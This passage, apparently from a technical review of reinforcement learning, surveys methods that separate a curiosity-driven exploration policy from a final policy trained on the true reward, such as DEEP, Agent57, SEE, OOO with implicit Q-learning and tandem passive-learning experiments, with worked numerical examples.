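If the exploration policy trains on the intrinsic reward alone, no $\lambda$ is needed to balance it against the true reward. Schäfer and colleagues trained DeA2C this way for 20,000 episodes with three seeds. In DeepSea 10, the final policy solved the task even though the exploration policy never earned high returns. In Hallway 20-20, the two policies diverged further, which seemed to hurt the final policy's performance.

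They then added a penalty on the difference between the policies, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For the final policy the penalty is

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log b(a \mid s)\big].$$

A similar penalty on the exploration policy limits how far curiosity can take it. The penalty on the final policy is riskier, because it puts the proxy's influence back into the final objective. The policy with the highest expected value after the penalty is

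$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto b(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha} .$$

Suppose the explorer leaves the goal 90% of the time, although staying is worth 0.1 more than leaving. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the best final policy under this objective stays only 23% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it stays more than 99.9% of the time.

In the runs that Schäfer and colleagues highlight, the penalties kept the policies close and made returns steadier. But when the team varied the strength of curiosity and how fast it faded, the penalties lowered the average return more often than they raised it. For example, the average at $\lambda = 4$ in Hallway 10-10 rose from 0.67 to 0.83, while the average at $\lambda = 10$ in DeepSea 10 fell from 0.93 to 0.74.

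### Letting both policies choose the action

Whitney and colleagues had earlier kept the data relevant by letting both policies influence each action. Their method, Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies (DEEP), multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each action and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the agent can go left or right. If the final policy goes right 10% of the time and the exploration policy 90%, the agent goes right half the time. If the final policy's figure drops to 0.1%, the agent goes right less than 1% of the time. This tends to keep the data close to what the final policy would do and lets the agent test its own estimates. The drawback is a greater risk of missing good actions, because an action that the final policy wrongly gives a very low probability is rarely tried again unless the exploration policy favours it very strongly.

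DEEP also keeps novelty rewards up to date by recomputing them every time it trains on a transition. The usual summed agent stores each reward when it collects the transition, so its buffer fills with rewards for places that are no longer new. DEEP also updates the exploration policy more aggressively than usual, which the summed agent couldn't do without disturbing what it has learned about the task.

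Whitney and colleagues tested DEEP on four simulated control tasks, each in its original form and in a harder version with sparse rewards and a narrower range of starting positions. They ran eight seeds and compared DEEP with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm that keeps its actions partly random. On the original tasks, DEEP matched or slightly outperformed plain SAC, while adding the novelty reward to the true reward significantly hurt performance on two of the four. On the harder versions, DEEP learned fastest. The summed reward beat plain SAC on two of these and did worse on the other two.

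They also built two corridor tasks. The first had a goal near the start with a reward of at most 0.1 and a goal at the far end with a reward of 1. Plain SAC learned to reach the near goal, while DEEP went on to reach the far one. The second had a single very small goal near the start, which SAC found sooner by moving at random while DEEP was exploring the rest of the corridor. Wide exploration is a disadvantage when the reward is close by, as in the reaching task of Yarats and colleagues.

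The gain depended on having separate policies. As a further control, Whitney and colleagues trained an agent with separate value estimates for the two rewards but a single policy that maximised their sum. It never did better than the ordinary agent trained on the summed reward.

### Families of policies in Atari games

An agent can also have many policies with different amounts of curiosity. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues built such an agent in *Never Give Up* (2020). Policy $i$ in the family maximises

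$$r^{\text{true}} + \beta_i\, r^{\text{proxy}},$$

and one member has $\beta = 0$, so it learns from the game score alone. That member is the final policy, and the others explore. The intrinsic reward combines novelty within the current episode with novelty over the whole of training. A state that is familiar from earlier episodes can therefore earn a reward again in the next one, which encourages the agent to keep revisiting the whole game.

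All the policies share one network, as the intentions in SAC-X share layers, so the curious policies can affect the final policy through the network as well as through the data. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that the agent doubled its base agent's performance in the Atari games where exploration is hardest. It was also the first to score in *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-made features, averaging 8,400 points. But Whitney and colleagues note that it learned no faster than its baseline early in training, because it was designed to reach high scores eventually.

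Never Give Up picked a policy uniformly at random for each episode. According to Vitalab's *Agent57* (2020), a summary of the agent that followed, the developers thought this explained Never Give Up's weaker scores in easier games. Agent57 instead learns how much to explore in each game and estimates the values of the true and intrinsic rewards separately. Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported in *Agent57* that it beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

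Agent57 needed a great deal of data to do so, and a later agent, MEME, learned much faster. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 averaged about 3,100 points in *Alien* after a billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion, while MEME had 84,000 after one billion. These scores show that a policy trained on the true reward can do well with data from much more curious policies, but not how much curiosity affected the way it played.

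### Exploring where the agent's estimates are wrong

Novelty is only a rough guide to what the final policy still has to learn. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, reward the explorer for finding mistakes in the final policy's values. Their proxy is the size of the temporal-difference error,

$$\big| r^{\text{true}} + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \big| ,$$

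where $a'$ is the final policy's choice in $s'$. Earlier attempts to maximise this error had been unstable, and their method, Stable Error-seeking Exploration (SEE), makes three changes.

The first change concerns tasks that end when the agent reaches the goal. An explorer rewarded for the sum of errors may avoid the goal, because 100 steps with an error of 0.1 add up to more than one step with an error of 1. SEE trains the explorer to maximize the largest single discounted error along the way, so prolonging the episode brings no benefit. The second change deals with errors that shrink as the final policy learns. SEE gives the explorer's value network a short description of the final policy's current value function, consisting of that function's outputs for 16 trial inputs, so that the network can account for the shrinking errors.

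The third change is in how the agent acts. The final policy and the explorer each propose an action, and SEE computes each action's advantage using the values of the policy that proposed it. It then chooses between the actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their advantages. If the advantages are 0.2 for the final policy's action and 1.2 for the explorer's, the agent takes the explorer's action 73% of the time. Griesbach and D'Eramo point out that DEEP's product needs the two policies to overlap substantially, whereas SEE can take an action that the final policy would hardly ever choose.

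They tested SEE on eight environments, each with dense rewards, sparse rewards, and sparse rewards with a penalty for every action, using 20 seeds and the same settings throughout. SEE did about as well as SAC alone with dense rewards and much better overall with action penalties. No SAC run learned to swing up a pendulum when actions were penalized. But SEE did not improve results on the simulated hopping robot, even with the difficult rewards. Removing SEE's changes one at a time showed that mixing the two policies helped the most, while seeking the largest single error sometimes made results worse.

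Random movement could occasionally reach every goal in these tests. Griesbach and D'Eramo did not compare SEE with curiosity rewards. SEE also has a version of the noisy-TV problem. If the true reward for an action is random, the error for that action never disappears, and the explorer may keep returning to it.

### Which policy the values describe

An agent can separate exploration from the task without training a second policy. It keeps a value estimate $q$ for the true reward and a separate bonus $b$, and chooses the action with the highest $q(s,a) + b(s,a)$. The final policy ignores $b$. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of computing the bonus.

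Two of these, RND and a related method called ACB, give a curiosity reward for each step and learn $b$ as the value of those rewards. The bonus for an action rises only after the agent has tried it and received a high reward, so an action that it has never tried may not look attractive. Wahab and colleagues' own method, VBE, starts with fixed random value functions $f_i$ and trains a predictor $\hat f_i$ for each. The bonus is the largest prediction error, $\max_i |\hat f_i(s,a) - f_i(s,a)|$, which is likely to be high for actions the agent has not tried. The predictors learn from the rewards

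$$r_i = f_i(s,a) - \gamma f_i(s',a').$$

When these are summed over time with discounting, each negative term cancels the next positive one, leaving only $f_i(s,a)$. The predictors therefore have to learn as gradually as $q$ does, and the bonus lasts about as long as the agent has something to learn.

In a 50-by-50 DeepSea grid without any true reward, VBE visited all 1,275 reachable squares within 10,000 episodes. ACB and RND quickly visited about 300 squares and then found few new ones.

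Wahab and colleagues also varied the policy whose values are estimated. A greedy target is computed as if the agent will choose by $q$ alone after the next step. An optimistic target is computed as if the agent will keep choosing by $q + b$, as it does during training. With simple linear networks, ACB and RND failed with the greedy target but beat VBE with the optimistic one. VBE did better with the greedy target.

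A likely explanation is that $b$ also depends on this choice. With a greedy target, $b$ counts only the novelty the agent would meet if it stopped exploring after one step. In DeepSea, where the early evidence favours going left, one move right followed by moves left reaches little that is new. With an optimistic target, the bonus can reflect a long series of moves to the right. VBE depends less on this choice because its bonus is already high for untried actions.

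But the optimistic target lets the proxy influence the true values. If the best action in the next state is worth 1 and the bonus would make the agent choose one worth 0.3, the optimistic target uses 0.3. The target still uses the true reward, but it undervalues the next state because the bonus would lead the agent to choose a worse action there. This bias disappears only if the bonus shrinks to zero. VBE's bonus always did so in Wahab and colleagues' experiments, though they know of no theory that guarantees it.

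### A final policy that ends on the proxy

Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization (IRPO) gives up the strict separation to avoid learning from another policy's data. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, start from a base policy with parameters $\theta$ and make one copy for each intrinsic reward. Each copy takes a few training steps, usually five, on its own intrinsic reward. IRPO then measures how well the resulting policies $\tilde\theta_k$ do on the true reward $J$ and works backwards through the training steps to see how the base policy should change:

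$$\sum_k w_k\, \nabla_\theta\, J\big(\tilde\theta_k(\theta)\big), \qquad w_k \propto e^{J(\tilde\theta_k)/\tau}.$$

When $\tau$ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the copy with the highest true return.

The output is the best of these copies, so its last training steps follow a proxy. The base policy learns to compensate for those steps. In a one-parameter example, suppose the true reward is highest at $\theta = 0$ and the proxy at $\theta = -2$, and each return falls as the squared distance from its highest point. Five gradient steps of size 0.05 on the proxy cover about 41% of the distance to $-2$. The base policy therefore settles at about 1.39, and the five steps move it to 0, so the output is still the best policy for the true reward.

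Cho and Tran show that IRPO can find the best policy that its proxy steps can reach, but it can find the best policy overall only if some starting point leads there. In nine navigation and reaching tasks, with ten seeds each, IRPO matched or beat five other methods on final performance. Random intrinsic rewards made its performance worse in one maze and only more variable in another.

Cho and Tran also tried training the base policy directly on the copies' data, using probability ratios as DeA2C does, but the results were poor and varied widely between runs. In another attempt, they switched to the ordinary gradient of the true reward once the agent had begun to earn it. In theory, this should have removed the restriction on which policies the agent could reach, but it lowered performance too.

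## Two learners trained on the same data

In Schäfer and colleagues' experiments, the final policies often learned unsteadily from a curious explorer's data. Either the explorer's data was poor, or the final policies had trouble learning from any data they had not collected themselves. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) separated these explanations in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using an experiment with no proxy reward.

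In an experiment that Ostrovski and colleagues call tandem learning, two agents have the same network architecture, learning algorithm and true reward. The active agent plays a game and learns from the results. The passive agent learns from the active agent's data and plays only in tests. Both receive the same batches of transitions in the same order, so the only differences are their random initial weights and that only the active agent chooses the actions that generate the training data.

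The data are, by design, good enough for the active agent to learn from. The passive agent's batches include every reward the active agent learned from, and each state appears equally often for both. If the passive agent does worse, it must be because it did not collect the data itself.

### Results on 57 Atari games

Both agents used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks. Its target for a transition is

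$$r + \gamma\, \bar Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{b} Q(s',b)\big),$$

where $\bar Q$ is an older copy of the network $Q$. One network picks the next action and the other values it, which reduces the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum. The active agent played each game for 200 million steps.

The passive agent generally did far worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over the 57 games. Their networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar values to the others. In about 12 games, the passive agent also strongly overestimated some values, and these errors grew as training went on.

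The likely explanation is that the data correct the active agent's mistakes but not the passive agent's. Suppose the active agent has six actions and moves at random 1% of the time. Each action it doesn't favour then appears about once in 600 visits to a state. If its network overrates one of these actions, the agent starts taking it on nearly every visit, and the estimate soon falls. If the passive agent's network overrates one, the data don't change, so only one visit in 600 provides evidence against the mistake. When the passive agent is tested, it takes the overrated action and reaches states that the data hardly cover, where its estimates are even worse.

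### Testing three causes

This explanation involves two possible causes, a narrow range of data and a network that generalises badly to rare actions. A third possible cause is bootstrapping, where the agent computes targets from its own estimates, so one error leads to others. Ostrovski and colleagues tested the three causes separately, mostly on four games.

To test the role of bootstrapping, they computed the passive agent's targets with the active agent's networks, so both agents trained on the same inputs and targets. The passive agent stopped overestimating relative to the active one, but its scores improved only slightly, and it still failed to learn properly in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the errors but is not their main source.

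Changing the data made more difference. When the active agent moved at random more often, the passive agent came closer to its score, although the active agent played worse. The game also sometimes repeated the previous action at random, but this had little effect because it did not add new actions to the data. A larger replay buffer helped somewhat, but it mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training did not explain its weaker performance.

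On small control tasks, the gap between the agents shrank with wider networks and grew with deeper ones. One sentence in the appendix reverses these directions, apparently by mistake. In another test on Atari, the passive agent used some of the active agent's five layers and trained only the rest. It did better the more layers it shared, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the last layer.

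This result suggests that sharing layers between policies, as SAC-X does, may help the final policy learn from the other policies' data. The evidence is indirect because the shared layers in the tandem test had learned only from the true reward.

Ostrovski and colleagues also trained the passive network to copy the active network's values for every action, including those the active agent had not taken. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games. The passive network could therefore represent a much better policy, but it had mostly lacked information about the actions missing from the data.

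### A good policy that gets worse

In the forked version of the experiment, one agent trains normally for part of the run, and the experimenters then copy it. The original stops learning but keeps playing. The copy starts with the same weights and continues to learn, but only from the original's data.

The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though it already played well at the start and the data came from its own initial policy. When Ostrovski and colleagues froze the replay buffer instead, performance declined more slowly, probably because the buffer held data from many successive versions of the policy.

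They then replaced Q-learning with simpler methods. SARSA estimates the value of the policy that collected the data, so its targets do not use the best-looking next action. Monte Carlo regression predicts the total reward that followed each action, without bootstrapping. Its predictions became accurate on the data, but an agent that used them to choose actions still collapsed. A final policy can therefore predict the results of the explorer's actions very well and still choose badly, because it has to compare those actions with ones the explorer seldom took.

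*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) qualifies this result. In its forked experiments, Monte Carlo regression and a method similar to SARSA also lost performance, but on most games less than Q-learning did. So bootstrapping from the highest estimate may do more harm than the first experiments suggested.

### How much of its own data an agent needs

Ostrovski and colleagues next let both agents play and fill separate buffers. The formerly passive agent trained on a mix of data from both buffers. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of that data was its own, and disappeared when half was.

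In a later test, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, trained two agents from a shared buffer, with the first playing only 10% of the episodes. Across 55 Atari games, the first agent did clearly worse than the one that played the other 90%, and the same pattern appeared with simulated robots. The gap narrowed as the first agent's share of the episodes rose.

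The two percentages measure different things. In the earlier test, 10% of the agent's training data came from its own buffer, which could hold a lot of experience. In the later test, the agent had produced only 10% of the data in the shared buffer. Lin and colleagues also trained groups of ten agents on shared data, ensuring that at least half of each agent's training data was its own. This did not help, which suggests that replaying a small amount of an agent's own experience more often is no substitute for collecting more.

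Most members of these groups did worse than an agent that trained alone on the same amount of data. But they did better than the agent that played 10% of the episodes in a pair, even though each member had also produced only about a tenth of its data. Lin and colleagues think the wider coverage from ten different players probably helped. If so, an explorer that tries many different things can partly offset the disadvantage of learning from its data.

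They also found that sharing layers helped the individual agents but made them behave more alike. As an alternative, they kept the networks separate and trained each one to predict the other agents' values as well as its own. On a simulated humanoid, this cut the gap between a group member and a lone agent from about 3,000 points to about 500.

### Agents that learn a model of their environment

The problem also occurs outside Q-learning. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the tandem experiment on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict what will happen next and trains its policy on sequences of predicted events. They also tested a second passive agent that had all the active agent's data from the start. Both passive agents generally did worse than the active one.

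In a maze, only the active agent learned to reach the goal. The median position along its final route had 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent that had all the data from the start and 37 for the one trained in tandem. The passive agents had reached places that their models could not predict well. Giving them the active agent's model almost eliminated the gap for a hopping robot but left a large one for a four-legged robot, so the policy can also go wrong when the model is the same.

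Adding 10% of its own data was generally enough for the passive agent to match the active one. Chen and colleagues then let the agent collect new data only when its prediction errors were at least 1.35 times as large in test episodes as on stored data. It needed 5.67% on average, counting only the data it trained on and not its interactions in the test episodes.

Chen and colleagues also tested a two-policy design whose explorer earned rewards for reaching situations where several learned models disagreed. Copies that learned in tandem now did about as well as the original agent in most tasks. A likely reason is that the original's final policy had not collected the data either, so it had no advantage over the copies.

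When the task was to make the four-legged robot run using camera images, purely exploratory data produced much worse policies than task-driven data. Adding the exploration reward to the true reward with equal weight gave better results on that task than the true reward alone. The explorer had to cover more than the usual route to the goal without spending most of its time on irrelevant states.

### When the final policy never acts

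In DeRL, the final policy learns from another agent's data, as the passive agent does, with the added difficulty that the explorer pursues a different reward. If the final policy does badly, the proxy may not be the cause. A designer could check by training a passive agent on data from an agent that pursues only the true reward. If that passive agent also does badly, at least part of the problem is that the learner has no data of its own. But this check requires a task that an agent can learn without the proxy, which is often impossible when rewards are sparse.

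The most direct remedy is to let the final policy act part of the time, as SAC-X does, so that it can correct its own overestimates. But this does little about omission.

Keeping the explorer close to the final policy is another option. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, studied a leader that learns from its own data and from several followers. The leader weights each follower's transition by the usual probability ratio, $w_i$. A standard measure of how much the data are then worth is the effective sample size,

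$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose a follower takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while the leader would take them 9% and 91% of the time. The importance weights are then 0.1 and 9.1, and 100 of the follower's transitions are only about as useful as 12 of the leader's. Shitanda and colleagues limited how much the followers' policies could differ from the leader's, and the leader learned faster and reached higher scores on difficult robot tasks. The limit changes only the followers' objective, so it avoids the risk in Schäfer and colleagues' penalty on the final policy. Griesbach and D'Eramo mixed their two policies' actions for a similar reason, because policies with different objectives can become arbitrarily different and make learning unstable.

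A final policy that never acts during training can still succeed. In experiments on balancing a pole on a cart, *NFQ2.0* (2025) found that learning could be largely separated from exploration when the data included good attempts that reached the goal. The stored data could even support learning a different task. Choosing the best version of the policy and deciding when to stop training were harder, because they required testing on the real system.

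Look-up tables avoid the network's false generalisations, but they may need a lot of data. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if the data-collecting policy is fixed in advance, the number of episodes needed can grow as $A^{\min(S-1,H)}/\varepsilon^2$, where $A$ is the number of actions, $S$ the number of states, $H$ the length of an episode and $\varepsilon$ the permitted loss of return. With 4 actions, 11 states and 10 steps, the numerator is about a million. Jin and colleagues' explorer avoids this exponential growth because it adapts its policy to the data it has already collected.

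### Replaying the training of a language model

A similar instability appears in language models. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every response a model produced while learning mathematics by reinforcement learning. They then started again from the original model and repeated the same updates on the same responses in the same order. The retrained model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose at first, then fell almost to zero by step 100. Capping probability ratios at 2 delayed the drop until about step 600. Unlike the two Atari agents, the two models started with identical weights, so even tiny numerical differences may be enough to make them diverge.

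*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps to explain how such differences grow. If $b$ is the policy that produced the data and $\pi$ is the learner, an uncorrected policy-gradient update is on average

$$\mathbb{E}_b[r\,\nabla \log \pi] = \mathrm{Cov}_b(r, \nabla \log \pi) + \mathbb{E}_b[r]\;\mathbb{E}_b[\nabla \log \pi].$$

The covariance reflects which choices earn more reward. The other term is zero when the two policies are the same. Otherwise it moves the learner toward $b$ if the average reward is positive and away from $b$ if the average is negative. If every response earns a reward of 1, no response is better than another, but the learner still moves toward $b$.

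In a two-policy system, this drift could make the final policy copy the explorer's habits even though its reward contains no proxy. Subtracting the average reward of the responses does not remove the drift, because the drift applies at every point in a response. After a bad start, the expected reward is below average and the update pushes the learner away from $b$. Sheng and colleagues show that such a push can make a small difference between the policies grow with each update. Score centering cancels the drift by subtracting the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ under $b$ at each point. In their tests it slowed the divergence, but the replayed model still fell behind eventually, even with probability ratios added.

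Imitation worked much better. Sheng and colleagues trained the original model to reproduce the saved responses, whether correct or not, without using any rewards. On four benchmarks, its scores stayed within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the first run's on average. Imitation avoids the passive agent's problem because it doesn't have to estimate the value of responses that are missing from the data. But it copies the policy that produced the data, so if that policy had pursued a proxy, the imitator would learn to do the same.

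Other recent methods combine another model's responses with the learner's own. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) applies this to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. Training on a mixture worked better than training on the other model's responses alone. On Sudoku, however, the learner's responses usually scored lower than the other model's. Comparing the two sets together therefore kept penalising the learner's responses, which became shorter and shorter until training collapsed. Comparing each response only with others from the same model kept training stable.

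*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) uses the two kinds of data one after the other. A novelty-seeking model first searches for solutions, and a second model imitates the correct ones. The second model then trains on its own answers with a reward for correctness alone, so it can find and correct its mistakes. In a single round, the explorer receives 200 of the 300 reinforcement-learning updates and the second model receives the other 100.

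## Retraining the final policy offline after exploration

The final policy can also be trained after exploration ends, using all the data the explorer collected. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL* and called it Offline-to-Online-to-Offline reinforcement learning, or OOO. "Offline" means learning from stored data without acting, and "online" means learning while acting.

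1. If a dataset already exists, the explorer first trains on it, using the true reward plus a novelty bonus from random network distillation.
2. The explorer acts in the environment for a fixed number of steps and keeps learning from the old and new data together.
3. A new policy with untrained networks then learns from all the data, using only the true reward and a pessimistic algorithm. This is the final policy.

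Retraining takes extra computation but no extra interaction with the environment. DeRL also trains its final policy on the true reward alone, but does so during exploration and without pessimism. In OOO, the final policy never acts during training, so it can't correct its overestimates, like the passive agent in the tandem experiment. Pessimistic training is meant to prevent these overestimates.

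### How implicit Q-learning avoids unsupported actions

For most of their tests, Mark and colleagues retrained with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. IQL replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target, which includes untried actions, with a value $V(s')$ that it learns only from recorded actions. It minimises two losses,

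$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big], \quad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise.

At $\tau = 0.9$, the first loss penalises setting $V(s)$ below a recorded action's value nine times as much as setting it above by the same amount, so $V(s)$ moves towards the better actions. Suppose 10% of the recorded actions in a state are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Then $V(s)$ is 0.1 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.5 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.92 at $\tau = 0.99$. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that $V(s)$ never exceeds the value of the best action the data support, and approaches that value as $\tau$ approaches 1. The proof assumes exact estimates, which a neural network doesn't provide.

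The second loss is an ordinary squared error, so $Q$ averages over the outcomes that followed an action. If both steps used the same asymmetric loss, an action that once led to a good state by luck would look like a good action.

The policy then learns by weighted imitation. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\beta (Q(s,a) - V(s))} \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big]$$

over the recorded actions, which means copying them all but giving more weight to the better ones. With exact values, the result is proportional to the explorer's own action frequencies times the exponential weight. Suppose the explorer took the better of two actions only 20% of the time, and that action is worth 0.5 more than the other. The final policy takes it 53% of the time at $\beta = 3$ and 97% of the time at $\beta = 10$. Some of the explorer's habits can therefore survive in a policy that trains on the true reward alone, even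 when its value estimates are perfect.

### Sampling rare successes more often

IQL's values also depend on how common the good actions are. If the valuable action in the earlier example makes up 1% of the records instead of 10%, $V(s)$ at $\tau = 0.9$ falls from 0.5 to 0.08. Sparse rewards make this worse. If 100 of a million stored transitions earned the reward, only about 1 in 40 random batches of 256 transitions contains any of them.

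For their harder tasks, Mark and colleagues therefore sampled successes more often. With probability $\alpha$, the learner draws a transition from the rewarded ones, and otherwise it draws from the whole dataset:

$$(s,a,s',r) \sim \alpha\, \mathrm{Unif}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{success}}) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{Unif}(\mathcal{D}).$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the same batch of 256 contains about 26 successes. Only the final policy trains on this altered mixture, so the change does not affect exploration.

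Selecting transitions by their outcomes can inflate value estimates when outcomes are random. Suppose an action succeeds 10% of the time and each success is 100 times as likely to be sampled as each failure. About 92% of the samples for that action are then successes, so its estimated value is far too high. This can't happen in a deterministic task, because the same action in the same state always has the same result.

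### A shorter path under the wall

Mark and colleagues illustrate the method with an example they describe as somewhat exaggerated. A point starts near (0, 0.5) and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal at (1, 0.15). A wall at $x = 0.5$ stands between them, running from $y = 0.1$ to $y = 1.2$. The path over the wall is at least 2.0 units long, and the path under it is about 1.1. The offline data consist of 100 noisy trajectories that all go over the wall.

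When IQL trained on these data and continued online without a bonus, it explored only around the demonstrations and kept to the long path. Mark and colleagues then added a count-based bonus of roughly $5/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a state. With it, the agent covered much more of the space and sometimes reached the goal from below, but its policy became worse than plain IQL's.

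The bonus weight of 5.0 explains why. An action that the agent has already tried 25 times still gives a bonus as large as the goal reward, and the agent can collect bonuses at every step. The best policy for the summed reward therefore doesn't direct the agent to the goal. As at the junction, optimising the summed reward better would not help.

A new policy trained with IQL on the same data, using only the goal reward, found the short path, even though no stored trajectory followed it from start to finish. IQL passes values between states, so it could join useful parts of different trajectories, which is called stitching. A policy that copied whole trajectories could not have found this path.

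### Hands, kitchens and sparse locomotion

The main tests used a simulated robot hand and a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. Besides IQL, Mark and colleagues used Cal-QL, a method related to conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions the current estimates favour and raises those of recorded actions. For OOO with Cal-QL, they retrained the final policy with CQL. The table shows normalised returns averaged over five runs.

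| Task | Cal-QL | OOO with Cal-QL | IQL | OOO with IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand: relocate object | 11.7 | 25.6 | 23 | 61 |
| Hand: open door | 87.2 | 90.8 | 84 | 94 |
| Hand: turn pen | 74 | 96.4 | 97 | 97 |
| Kitchen: partial data | 85 | 71.6 | 85 | 99 |
| Kitchen: mixed data | 70.5 | 69 | 63 | 85 |
| Kitchen: complete data | 65.3 | 96.5 | 48 | 70 |
| Average | 65.6 | 75 | 66.7 | 84.3 |

OOO raised the average score for both base methods but lowered two of the kitchen scores with Cal-QL, one from 85 to 71.6. OOO changes both the data and the final training, so it is unclear from these scores which change caused the drops. The Cal-QL runs had 250,000 online steps, while the IQL runs had 1 million for the hand tasks and 4 million for the kitchen tasks. With the longer budgets, an improved version of Cal-QL came close to the maximum score without OOO.

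Mark and colleagues then removed important parts of the offline data. In one dataset, the demonstrations ended while the hand was still grasping a hammer, before it hit the nail. IQL scored 6 on this task and OOO with IQL scored 104. In a maze where a simulated ant had no data from around the goal, IQL scored 0 and OOO with IQL scored 21, but OOO with Cal-QL still scored 0. In a simpler maze, OOO raised IQL's score from 127 to 217, but a single policy trained on the true reward plus the bonus with TD3, an ordinary off-policy method, scored 233. That policy itself acted in the maze, so it could correct its own mistakes.

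On two locomotion tasks with sparse rewards and no offline data, RLPD, an ordinary online learner, never reached the goal. Adding the bonus raised the average success rate to 27.5%, and OOO raised it to 73%. Some final policies succeeded even though the corresponding exploration policy didn't reach the goal when tested. Mark and colleagues found that these harder tasks needed both a more heavily weighted bonus and more frequent sampling of successes, so removing the bonus from the final reward may not account for the whole gain.

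### What the controls isolate

Further training could not be relied on to remove the exploration policies' bias. In two tasks that Mark and colleagues tracked, the average bonus never approached zero, and in the ant maze it rose during training.

On the relocation task, adding the bonus made the IQL explorer worse, but a separate policy trained on that explorer's data did better than plain IQL, so better data alone don't explain the improvement either.

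The fresh start is another possible explanation, because networks can overfit to the first data they see and then learn poorly from later data, a problem known as primacy bias. To test this, Mark and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch on the same data but kept the bonus in its reward, frozen at its current level. It did much worse than the policy trained on the true reward alone, so a fresh start is not enough without a change of reward. A fresh start can still help, though. In the ant maze, a final policy trained from scratch clearly beat one that continued from an earlier final policy.

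The last control replaced IQL with TD3. TD3 uses the lower of two value estimates in its targets, which limits overestimation, but it doesn't keep the policy close to recorded actions. Trained on the same data, TD3 failed on both the ant maze and the relocation task, and its value estimates exploded.

Together, these controls show that the final policy needed both the true reward and some protection against extrapolation. They don't measure how much the bonus influenced that policy by shaping the data.

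Retraining also needed some tuning. When training on the stored data showed signs of overfitting, such as falling or exploding value estimates, Mark and colleagues used a smaller value network or stopped CQL early. For the hammer task, they divided the rewards by 100 to keep training stable. These adjustments required no further interaction with the environment, but the final policy's performance can be sensitive to them.

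### When ordinary off-policy learning is enough

A year earlier, Yarats and colleagues had found that pessimism can be unnecessary. They compared TD3 with plain imitation and three pessimistic methods on their relabelled exploratory datasets, known as ExORL, and TD3 usually did best. On data from an agent that had pursued the task itself, the best method was TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that also rewards the policy for imitating recorded actions.

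Mixed datasets gave similar results. With the dataset size fixed at a million transitions, replacing a small share of the task data with exploratory data let TD3 match the score that TD3+BC reached on task data alone. On new tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with 25% exploratory data as with 100%.

Yarats and colleagues also tested an explorer that maximised the task reward plus a novelty reward, as OOO's explorer does. TD3 beat TD3+BC on that explorer's data too, so the explorer's objective is unlikely to explain why TD3 worked in one study and failed in the other. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. A million steps can cover much of the data needed to train a simulated walker. Mark and colleagues used a large maze and a hand with many joints, where successes were rare. They argue that in environments this large, even a strong exploration bonus leaves too much uncovered. Yarats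 and colleagues had named robot manipulation and harder exploration problems as the next things to test.

### How much coverage each method needs

The theory fits this explanation. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), guarantees for methods without pessimism require the data to cover every policy the learner might consider. Pessimistic methods need the data to cover only one good policy to do nearly as well as that policy. The first requirement bounds the concentrability ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ for every policy $\pi$, while the second bounds it for only one.

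A simple form of pessimism lowers each estimate by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. In the earlier example with ten actions, lowering each estimate by twice its typical error cuts the chance of a wrong choice from 79% to about 1.4%.

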